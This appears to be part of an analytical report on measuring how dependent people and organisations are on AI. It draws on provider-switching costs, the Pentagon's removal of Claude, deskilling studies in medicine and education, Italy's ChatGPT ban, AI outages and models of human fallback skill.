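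Sending the history to Qwen cost about 13 times DeepSeek's cached price for the shortest history and 26 times for the longest, but 44 to 47 percent less than sending it to DeepSeek uncached. The large multiple therefore comes from losing DeepSeek's cache discount, which customers who stay with DeepSeek also lose whenever their cache expires.

Sending a history to a new provider costs very little money. The paper lists a price of 0.8 yuan, or about 11 US cents, per million uncached tokens for the Qwen model, so sending the longest history costs about three cents. The claims office could move a history of that length for each of its 8,000 AI-assisted cases for about 250 dollars. At 10 dollars per million tokens, the price Taboga gives for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, it would pay about 16,000 dollars, which is still much less than the 70,000 euros it expects to spend on new connections to its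 other systems. The new provider also caches the history on the first request, so the customer doesn't pay the full rate every time.

Delay might bother the clerks more. With the longest history, DeepSeek took 1.5 seconds to begin its answer and Qwen took 70.6. Qwen still took 41.4 seconds once it had cached the history, so most of the delay came from a slower service and would continue after the move.

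### Asking what payment people would accept

The cost of giving up AI is harder to infer from behaviour, because few regular users give it up altogether. Researchers can instead ask people how much money they would accept to go without it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) developed this method for other digital services in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*. They offered people different sums to give up a service for a set period, and estimated the sum at which half would accept. For Facebook, they carried out some of the offers, so respondents had a reason to answer truthfully. In 2016, the median American user wanted about 48 dollars to give up Facebook for a month. In a version where the offers were hypothetical, the median respondent wanted about 17,500 dollars to go without any search engine for a year.

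The Facebook question covered a single product, while the search question covered a whole category. The difference matters for AI because someone who gives up only ChatGPT can turn to Claude, and will ask for a payment that reflects the inconvenience of switching. To measure exit cost, the question has to cover every AI system. Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans about generative AI as a whole in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). Users wanted an average of $98 to go without it for a month, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for about 82 million users.

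Going without AI for a month differs from giving it up for good, because people can postpone some tasks but have little time to adapt. The sum they ask for also depends on whether others give it up. A clerk might want a large sum to work without AI while colleagues kept it, and much less if the whole office stopped. People also tend to demand more to part with something than they would have paid to get it, which raises the figure. Someone who hasn't noticed that their skills have faded will ask for too little.

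The question adds little for an organisation with good accounts. The claims office's manager should want about 80,000 euros a month, minus the AI fees saved, once the office has adapted. The method is more useful for private users, whose losses don't appear in any accounts.

### Forced exits

Claude was the first AI model approved for the American military's classified networks, and until early 2026 it was the only one, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous warfare. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its products removed as soon as practical and within 180 days, or by 2 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

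In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude on military networks, said replacing the model itself was simple. Removing each integration, getting security approval for the replacement and retraining people were the slow parts. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, worried that operators would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, it would take more than a month just to start moving operations in Iran off Anthropic's products.

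Contractors also had to stop using Claude. Ten defence companies in one investor's portfolio were replacing it within days of the first announcement, according to Capital Brief. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. According to the same report, in Air Force Times (2026), Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, its intelligence and targeting platform, because it used workflows built with Claude Code. Developers stood to lose agents they had made to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to querying datasets by hand in Excel, so for those tasks the Pentagon was briefly working without AI.

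The move took much less time than Saunders's estimate. On 10 September, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, according to a BBC report relayed by 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). That was seven months after the order and about a month past the deadline.

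Seven months is an imperfect measure of how hard the work was. Some staff had delayed, hoping the two sides would settle, which made the move look harder than it was. The completion date also doesn't capture that the replacements may have been worse for some work. Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, said the transition had "been great" and that Maven's users preferred the newer ChatGPT. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished what took four hours on government systems, but attributed this to missing features, such as the ability to build agents. Saunders called the financial cost substantial but gave no total. Anthropic's contract, worth up to 200 million dollars, indicates what the Pentagon might have paid for the service, not what it cost to leave.

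Michael concluded that, regardless of who was right in the dispute, relying on one model had been a mistake and the Pentagon needed several. But one official told Vincent that staff are no longer allowed to bring in a product they haven't run through AI at least once. If that rule becomes common, the Pentagon's cost of giving up AI could rise even as its cost of changing provider falls.

Some customers get less notice than the Pentagon. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would disable two of its models for all customers after the government imposed export controls on them. A customer that loses its AI before a replacement is ready bears both the cost of changing provider and the cost of working without AI. If the claims office had to work without AI for a month before its new system started, it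 would lose about 180,000 euros of output on top of the 230,000 euros for a planned change.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees said that removing Chinese open-weight models from American companies would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They were arguing for restrictions on those models, and Saunders's estimate shows that such forecasts can be too long. But the Pentagon was one customer under orders with a deadline, whereas many separate companies have adopted the Chinese models and may have customised them. The developers also have less power over these companies than Anthropic had over the Pentagon, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the developer does. It would be forced to stop mainly if its own government banned the model.

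## Testing what people can still do without AI

How much people would lose by giving up AI depends heavily on what they can still do without it. The claims office's drop to 5,000 cases a month doesn't measure this, because output also depends on how many clerks there are and how late they stay. To measure unaided skill, the office has to test individual clerks on cases without the AI.

### Designing the test

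Suppose an insurer's clerks decide 80 percent of test cases correctly before their branch introduces AI. A year later, working without it, they get 68 percent right. AI may not have caused the whole 12-point drop, since the insurer could have rewritten its policies during the year. At a branch that never adopted AI, scores fell 4 points over the same period, from 79 to 75 percent. Subtracting this from the 12-point drop gives 8 points as the best estimate of AI's effect. Randomly choosing which clerks get AI would make the estimate more reliable, because a branch that hasn't adopted AI may differ in other ways.

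The two tests should be equally hard but shouldn't reuse cases that clerks might remember. The office can split its test cases into two sets and have half the clerks start with each. Mismatched tasks were a problem in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026), which compared 181 university students' scores on assignments, where they could use AI, with their scores on supervised exams, where they couldn't. The assignment scores were much higher, but assignments and exams also differed in format, stakes and timing, so Fan couldn't attribute the gap to AI.

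Testing people without AI also requires checking that they aren't using it. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35 percent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter warnings only reduced this to about 25 percent, so the researchers moved to another platform where they could record screens. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.2 million interactions on a maths-learning platform. After ChatGPT came out, students' scores fell on supervised tests but rose on unsupervised ones, so anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have concluded that the students were improving.

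Fan recommends testing after a delay and including unfamiliar problems, because people can do well right after practice but remember little a month later. The groups also need to be large. Fan suggests planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations in everyday use (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical score is from the average). With 40 clerks in each group, the office could reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

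After the second test, the clerks should work without AI for a few weeks and then take a third. Without the third test, the office can't distinguish a skill that returns in two weeks from one that takes years to rebuild.

### Lost skill, missing skill and withheld effort

A clerk can fail an unaided test for different reasons. A veteran may have forgotten how to value a damaged roof, and would need a refresher. A recruit who has always worked with AI may never have learned how, and would need full training. A third clerk may know how but give up after a minute because they are used to instant answers, and would need a reason to try.

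To detect lost skill, researchers have to test trained people before they start using AI and again afterwards. To detect skill that people never acquired, they can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without AI, then test everyone unaided. To detect withheld effort, they can offer a randomly chosen half of the people tested a bonus for each correct answer. If the gap between AI users and the others closes among those offered the bonus, the AI users had the skill but weren't making the effort to use it.

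Most experiments so far have tested beginners. The evidence on skilled people losing what they once had is much thinner.

### Experienced doctors after AI arrives

The best-known study of lost skill is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. They used it on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent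 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison centres without AI, and a lot else changed that winter. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed up appointments, and the four centres did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The patients examined without AI were also slightly younger and more often male. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a decline. But Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which can strongly affect how many adenomas they find. Doctors may have withdrawn it faster in the second period because they had nearly twice as many patients.

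Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3 percent, lower than before the doctors had it. Their skills might have declined so much that AI couldn't make up the difference. But the rate could also be lower because the new patients had fewer adenomas or because everyone was rushed. The decline was also very uneven. The 14 male doctors' rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while the five female doctors' rate fell by 15.1, so a few doctors may account for much of the result.

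The study also can't distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who still has the skill but has stopped looking carefully could resume doing so at any time.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report in *Nature*, describes the colonoscopy study alongside an older case that looks more like forgetting. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. After losing the system, the accountants no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. They had once had these skills, but the study had no comparison group.

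### Students and developers learning with AI

The evidence on learning is stronger because researchers could randomise. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised and then took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely matched a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to practise with textbooks and notes, with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, or with a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints but not the answer.

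The chatbot raised practice scores by 48 percent and the tutor by 127 percent. On the exam, the chatbot classes scored 17 percent lower than the textbook classes, while the tutor classes did about the same. The textbook classes averaged only about 32 points out of 100, so the 17 percent gap was 5.4 points. Exam results counted towards students' grades, so withheld effort is unlikely to explain the gap. The chatbot students didn't think they had learned any less, so a survey would not have revealed the gap.

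The students most often asked the chatbot for the answer, and it was right only about half the time. The experiment's biggest limitation is that each exam came straight after practice, so the results don't show whether the gap lasted. The experiment also covered only one subject at one school, with a 2023 model.

Shen and Tamkin, in work for Anthropic, ran a similar experiment with 52 software developers. They all had to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used, and half had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, and some of them spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

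Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four developers had it write all their code and averaged 39 percent, while seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65 percent. But these groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the seven may have been keener to learn. The quiz came immediately after the tasks, and everyone had been told to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged delegation. The developers failed to acquire a new skill rather than losing one they already had, though Lenharo reports the experiment as evidence of deskilling.

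A few studies followed people for longer. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 24 percent of the 29 students who had used AI couldn't recall any line of the code they had just submitted, and this rose to 41 percent at a later test. Among the 26 who had worked without AI, the figure was 4 percent both times. However, the students without AI had also spent about 50 percent longer on the tasks, and remembering a line of code is not the same as being able to program. In *ChatGPT as a Cognitive Crutch*, Barcaui (2025) gave 120 students a surprise test after 45 days. According to Fan, those who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied traditionally.

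*The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, by Strömberg and colleagues, tracked 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months, according to Gülen (2026), *Study links AI-assisted homework to lower exam scores*. Adopting AI raised homework scores by 18 percent and cut homework time by about 30 percent, while exam results fell by 20 percent, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Study finds AI boosted homework scores 18%—then tanked exam results 20%*. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users did equally well in exams, according to The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years*. However, students chose whether and how to use AI, and those who rushed their homework might have done badly anyway.

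Other trials found either no harm or a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, let some of their 211 students use AI during a learning session and then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored about 0.27 standard deviations higher. Part of the advantage remained a week later, although both groups had forgotten some of the material. However, students who had used AI were also more likely to break the rules on the first test, which may have inflated their scores.

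Fan's review covers more results like these. A different Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 117 students in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to knowledge. Kumar and colleagues (2026) had 968 adults practise empathic communication while an AI assessed their attempts, and most of the skills measured improved by nearly a standard deviation. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues found only marginally significant gains on a delayed maths test, and only when the AI tutor was part of a programme that required students to master each exercise.

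People seem to learn more when they do the thinking and the AI explains or corrects than when it gives them the answer. The study of the hint-giving tutor in Turkey is good evidence for this, because the researchers decided who got the tutor. In most of the other studies, people chose how to use the AI, so differences between those people could partly explain the pattern. Fan concludes that none of this evidence can show whether AI is eroding skills across a whole population. The experiments that measure learning involve at most about a thousand people, and the huge logs of AI use contain no test scores.

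### Giving up sooner

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure effort directly by letting people skip problems. In their first experiment, one group solved 12 fraction problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar while another had no help. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the comparison group solved 74 percent and skipped 11 percent.

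Skipping explains only part of that gap. The AI group correctly solved about 71 percent of the problems it attempted, and the comparison group about 83 percent. If the AI group had skipped as rarely as the comparison group and kept its 71 percent success rate, it would have solved about 63 percent of all the problems, closing 6 points of the 17-point gap. Skipping is an imperfect measure of effort because people also skip problems they can't do.

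The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect because of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They removed anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who were bad at fractions could pass this check by copying answers, so more of them stayed in. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points (71 percent in the AI group against 77 in the other group), and the difference in skipping (10 percent against 7) was no longer statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found larger differences, with 76 percent solved against 89 and 8 percent skipped against 1.

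All three experiments tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so the effect may have faded within hours. Participants also knew that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so some may have felt that three extra fraction problems without the promised assistant weren't worth the effort. Offering a bonus for correct answers would test that explanation.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) uses a helpful method for studying people who choose how much help they get. Participants solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period when AI was available, and the researchers randomly varied how much each request for help cost. Participants who asked for help later solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who never asked, but this comparison is biased if weaker solvers ask more often. Comparing everyone who faced a low cost with everyone who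 faced a high one avoids this bias, because the cost was assigned at random.

### Computing an erosion rate

Researchers who want to compare studies of different lengths can convert each loss into a rate. The simplest assumption is that people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill every week. If skill starts at $S_0$ and erodes at rate $\varepsilon$, then after $t$ weeks it is

$$S(t) = S_0\, e^{-\varepsilon t}.$$

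If a test finds that people have lost a fraction $L$ of their skill, the erosion rate and the half-life, the time it takes to lose half, are

$$\varepsilon = \frac{-\ln(1-L)}{t}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}.$$

In the colonoscopy study, the fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent is a relative loss of about 21 percent. Over 12 weeks, this gives a decay rate of $-\ln(0.79)/12$, or about 0.02 a week, and a half-life of about 35 weeks.

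That figure is much less precise than it looks. The study's confidence interval runs from a drop of 1.6 points, which would mean a half-life of nearly three years, to a drop of 10.5 points, which would mean about 18 weeks. The choice of 12 weeks is also debatable. The 22.4 percent is an average over the whole period after AI was introduced, and a typical examination in that period took place only about six weeks after the introduction. Using six weeks would double the rate. All of these estimates assume that AI caused the entire decline.

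A single before-and-after pair can't show that skill follows this curve, because any number of curves pass through two points. The detection rate might instead fall by half a point every week, or it might drop quickly once doctors start relying on AI and then stay level. The calculated detection rates, in percent, would be:

| Weeks after AI arrives | Same fraction lost each week | Same amount lost each week | Quick drop, then level |
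|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| 12 | 22.4 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 24 | 17.7 | 16.4 | 22.4 |
| 52 | 10.2 | 2.4 | 22.4 |

A second follow-up test at 24 weeks would identify the level curve, but with about 650 patients the margin of error is around 3 points, so researchers would need to wait longer to tell the other two curves apart. Averages also don't show how losses differ between people, so an average loss of 21 percent could mean that every doctor lost a fifth of their skill or that a fifth of them lost nearly all of it. These uncertainties would also affect any forecast of a collapse based on such a rate.

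### Measuring relearning separately

The erosion rate does not measure how quickly skill comes back. Suppose the Polish doctors had worked entirely without AI for four weeks and their detection rate had risen from 22.4 to 26.4 percent, recovering two thirds of the lost 6 points. The same kind of formula, applied to the gap, gives a relearning rate of $-\ln(1-2/3)/4$, or about 0.27 a week, which closes half the gap every two and a half weeks. A hospital could tolerate that, but if the same recovery took two years, patients would have a much higher risk of a missed adenoma in the meantime, even though the erosion rate would be the same.

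Neither Budzyń and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested people again after they had practiced again without AI. How quickly scores recover would also help distinguish lost skill from withheld effort. A score that recovers on the first morning probably reflects effort, while one that climbs over several weeks looks more like relearning. For people who never had the skill, the relevant figure is how long full training takes.

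### From individuals to a profession

A profession can lose its ability to work without AI even if none of its members forgets anything, because experienced people retire and are replaced by recruits who never learned to work without it. To measure this, researchers need to know how many people could still do the work, how many are really being trained to do it, and how long it would take to make up a shortage.

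Testing a random sample of workers gives an estimate of how many can still do their jobs without AI. Suppose a country employs 3,000 clerks to settle insurance claims, exactly as many as it would need without AI, but tests suggest that only 1,800 could do the job unaided. Some of the other 1,200 will be veterans who have lost the skill and might relearn it in weeks, while the rest never had it. Testers should count these two groups separately.

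Job figures give a rough idea of how many people are being trained to replace experienced workers. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, cites payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) on Americans aged 22 to 25. In June 2026, their employment in the occupations most exposed to generative AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The cause is disputed. The European Central Bank attributes weak youth employment in the euro area mainly to the economic cycle, and the OECD thinks language models have played a limited role. Hiring figures can also overstate training, because a recruit who approves AI decisions all day may never learn to make them.

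Catrinescu models a firm in which juniors become seniors only by practising on work that AI doesn't cover. As AI covers more, that practice shrinks. In the baseline version, the firm has fewer seniors than it needs from 2032, but lost output is only 1.5 percent in 2035 and reaches 9 percent by 2050. The firm's capacity for work that AI doesn't cover has already fallen 41 percent by 2035, so someone watching only output would notice the problem late. These dates depend on how fast AI absorbs experts' unwritten knowledge, which nobody has measured, and on the assumption that people don't become experts by working with AI. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) gives a partial counterexample to that assumption, reporting that customer-support agents kept some of their gains during outages of their AI assistant.

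Rebuilding takes longest when few people are left who can teach. Suppose none of the 1,200 can relearn quickly, training a clerk takes two years, and every three skilled clerks can train one newcomer at a time. If a tenth of the skilled clerks leave in each two-year period, their number grows by about 23 percent per period. If the country started rebuilding with 1,800 skilled clerks, it would have 3,000 again after six years. If it waited until only 900 were left, it would need twelve years.

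## Observing what happens when AI is withdrawn

The most direct way to measure an office's dependence on AI is to take the AI away and record what happens, because dependence is the loss that a withdrawal would cause. This captures how the whole office copes, as colleagues help each other, managers put urgent claims first, and people stay late. Testing clerks one at a time shows only who can still settle a claim without AI.

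People can lose access to AI through an outage, a legal ban or a drill. An outage comes without warning, so nobody can prepare for it, but it usually ends within hours. A ban can last for weeks and cover a whole country, though people find ways around it. In a drill, an organisation switches off its own AI. It can choose how long the drill lasts and which tasks it covers, but its staff know that the AI is coming back.

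### Separating the withdrawal from everything else

Measuring a withdrawal requires a comparison group, just as the insurer's skill test did. Suppose an office settles 2,000 claims in an ordinary week and 1,500 in a week with a public holiday when its AI is also down. A second office, whose AI kept working, also normally settles 2,000 claims and settled 1,900 that week. Subtracting the second office's change from the first's gives the estimated effect of the outage:

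$$(1{,}500 - 2{,}000) - (1{,}900 - 2{,}000) = -400$$

The outage therefore reduced output by about 400 claims, or 20 percent of the normal level. Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Percentage changes are a better comparison when the offices differ in size, because a holiday that reduces a large office's output by 100 claims might reduce a small office's by only 50.

The method assumes that both offices would have changed by the same amount if the AI had kept working. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two offices changed by similar amounts in earlier weeks. The method also gives a wrong estimate if the outage affects the second office. If 100 of the first office's claims moved to the second, the calculation would count those claims twice.

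### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. Italians regained access four weeks later. Economists have used the ban to study software developers, because their work on the code-hosting site GitHub leaves a public record.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared Italian developers with similar ones in France and Portugal, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. It measured productivity as the total of new projects, code updates and proposed changes to existing code. During the ban, productivity fell by 6.4 percent in Italy relative to the other two countries. Among novices, defined as the quarter of developers with the newest accounts, it fell by 15.2 percent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. More experienced developers showed no significant change.

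In the four weeks after the ban, the novices were still 8.5 percent below their earlier level, although the evidence is weak (significant only at the 10 percent level). ChatGPT was available again by then, so this gap isn't a withdrawal loss in the usual sense. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the ban disrupted novices' way of working for longer than it lasted. Some novices may also have abandoned a project during the ban and never gone back to it.

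The 6.4 percent is an average over all active developers, including those who never used ChatGPT. If a quarter of them used it and the ban had no effect on the rest, the users' loss would be about 26 percent. The study has no data on which developers were users. ChatGPT was only four months old, so its users were early adopters, who may have been unusually good at getting value from it or at managing without it. Their loss is therefore a poor guide to what ordinary users would lose today.

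The estimate also depends on which weeks before the ban are used as the baseline. Italian developers' relative productivity was about 6 percent higher seven and eight weeks before the ban than in the week just before it. This difference could be due to chance, but it is as large as the effect the study attributes to the ban. If we compare the ban period with only the four weeks before it, the study's weekly figures imply a drop of about 4 percent.

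Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied the same ban and reached almost the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed more than 36,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the ban and four after it. Overall output didn't change significantly, but less experienced Italian developers became about 2 percentage points more likely to produce something on a given day, from a base of 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down, or that ChatGPT had been distracting them.

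### Why the two studies disagree

The study's short length can't be the whole explanation. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to capture work that goes through cycles of design, coding and testing, but their own estimate for the first week of the ban is a drop of about 8 percent across all developers.

The two studies also define experience differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky's "less experienced" group is the newer half of all accounts, some six years old, so it includes many people whom Bonabi and colleagues would class as intermediate. Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure records only whether someone produced anything that day, so a developer who made ten code updates instead of twenty would count the same. They got similar results, however, when they measured the amount of activity.

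Part of the improvement that Kreitmeir and Raschky found is hard to believe. Their measure of accepted changes rose by nearly half among less experienced developers, within days of losing a chatbot that many of them had probably never used for work. The first version of their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), is another reason for caution. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days and then recovered. That figure was based on software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Such releases are rare, and broader measures for the same people on the same days showed no significant change.

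The study by Bonabi and colleagues is the better guide to a month without ChatGPT, since it covers the whole ban and has a much longer baseline. But it doesn't measure a month without AI, because people could get around the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a jump within days of the ban in Italians' searches for virtual private networks, which can hide a user's location, and in their use of Tor, another tool for getting around blocks. Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out evasion by looking at the first week alone, assuming few people would have found a way around the ban so soon. The jump in searches makes that assumption doubtful, and evasion would make the measured loss too small.

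Developers could also use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that the ban didn't cover. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 5.2 percent in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported, and by 8.5 percent in projects whose languages it didn't. They treat these results as similar, and the gap could be due to chance, but we would also expect it if some developers had switched to Copilot. Switching to another chatbot was harder. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in the European Union at the time.

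*AI and jobs* (2025), a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, found that AI raised productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials, 15 to 30 percent in field experiments and generally less in natural experiments such as bans. It attributes the smaller gains to the difficulty of fitting AI into real work. Leaky bans may also help to explain the pattern, because AI looks less useful than it is when people can evade the ban.

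### What outages can show

Researchers have many more withdrawals to study because AI outages have become more common. According to ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*, four major AI apps had a combined six days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. But many users can now switch to another provider. When Claude failed repeatedly in March 2026, Rowe (2026) switched to Gemini each time and carried on working. An outage at one provider therefore often shows how much disruption a temporary switch causes, and gives little idea of what would happen if every provider failed.

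Some workers can't switch to another AI system because their employer gives them a single built-in one. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies during customer chats. The assistant raised the number of problems its users solved per hour by 15 percent on average. It occasionally failed for a few minutes to a few hours, which let the researchers test whether agents had learned from it.

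During an outage one month after agents had started using the assistant, they handled chats barely faster than before they had it. During an outage after three months, they were clearly faster, even without its suggestions. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. So the agents seem to have learned from the AI's replies and kept some of the benefit when it went down.

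The size of the benefit is less certain. Chats during outages were 15 to 25 percent shorter than before the agents had AI, while chats with the AI running were only 10 to 15 percent shorter. Agents are unlikely to have worked better without the assistant than with it, so the chats during outages were probably different in some way. The study also lacked data on whether each of these chats solved the customer's problem.

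Withdrawing an AI assistant that teaches its users removes less than the assistant added, so Hirschman's view that the gain from trade equals the loss from stopping it doesn't hold here. If AI helps an agent solve 15 percent more problems and the agent can sustain half of that increase alone, withdrawing the AI removes only the other half.

### Postponed work and the loss after adjustment

An AI outage may only delay work by a few days. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, compares the outages with the activity of people who write automated trading programs for cryptocurrency networks. After an eight-hour disruption, the number of accounts releasing a new program fell to 67, 82 and 66 percent of its usual level over the first three days, then rose to 123 percent on the fourth. The dip lasted longer than the outage because programs go through several stages of development, and an interruption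 at an early stage delays a release that was still days away.

Releases fell by 33 percent when measured on the first day alone, but by about 15 percent over all four days. Traders missed 85 percent of a normal day's releases over the first three days combined, then made up 23 percent of a day's releases on the fourth. The remaining missed releases may have come later or not at all. Programs already in use kept trading, so these traders needed AI to develop their programs but not to run them.

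In the claims office, the loss on the first day is two and a half times the lasting loss, so a one-day test would exaggerate the lasting loss. But a one-day test can also hide a loss. Output may hardly fall if clerks spend the day returning phone calls and finishing half-done cases, which they couldn't do for a month.

### People who agree to go without

Planned withdrawals depend on people's cooperation, and the people who need AI most are the least likely to give it up. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem when it asked 57 experienced software developers to let chance decide whether they could use AI on each task. Between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Another didn't finish any of the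 tasks they had to do without AI.

With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time among ten developers who had been in an earlier study and 4 percent less among newcomers. Neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because the experiment lost the tasks and developers for which AI mattered most. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged some people from taking part.

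A small diary study shows that counting finished tasks can miss some effects of withdrawing AI. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea, most of them students, to work without language models for four working days. The participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one. Some put tasks off until the study was over, and others gave up on them. Several misjudged how long work would take without AI, and one worked overtime as a result. One stopped polishing the English in emails to their professor.

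Participants also reported understanding their own work better and feeling more ownership of it, and two found other people more helpful than a chatbot. But one said they wouldn't have taken part if they'd had a coding assignment that week. Oh and colleagues didn't measure output, so their study is useful for deciding what a drill should record, but not for estimating how large the loss was.

### The human fallback

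Reliable AI creates a problem for anyone who expects staff to take over when it fails. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a firm whose AI does better work than its employees but fails with probability $\pi$, and then an employee has to do the job alone. The firm chooses a level of engagement $h$, from 0 (the AI does everything while it is running) to 1 (all the work goes through the employee). Skill erodes at a rate that depends on $\gamma$ when the AI does the work. It grows at a rate that depends on $\phi$ when an engaged employee gets practice from the AI's failures. The two effects cancel out, and skill stays constant, when

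$$h = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + \phi\pi}.$$

In one illustration by Singh and colleagues ($\gamma = 0.3$ and $\phi = 0.5$), the required engagement level is 0.63 when the AI fails 35 percent of the time and 0.92 when it fails 5 percent of the time. Failures give employees practice, so the firm has to replace that practice deliberately as failures become rarer.

But the firm has the opposite incentive. If employees can't easily change jobs, a firm that expects its AI to become more reliable profits most by engaging them less, because it will need them less often. Competition for staff can change this, since people may prefer an employer who lets them build their skills.

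The required engagement rises this way because the model assumes that people learn from the AI's failures. If they learned only by working alongside the AI while it was running, the required level would be 0.375 however often it failed. The call-centre agents seem to have learned while their assistant was working, but someone who only approves finished decisions is less likely to.

Singh and colleagues list several ways organisations keep people engaged. Some have settings where nobody uses AI, or require staff to handle a minimum number of cases before getting access to it. Others ask people to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. A regular drill measures how well people cope without AI and also gives them some practice.

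### Designing a useful drill

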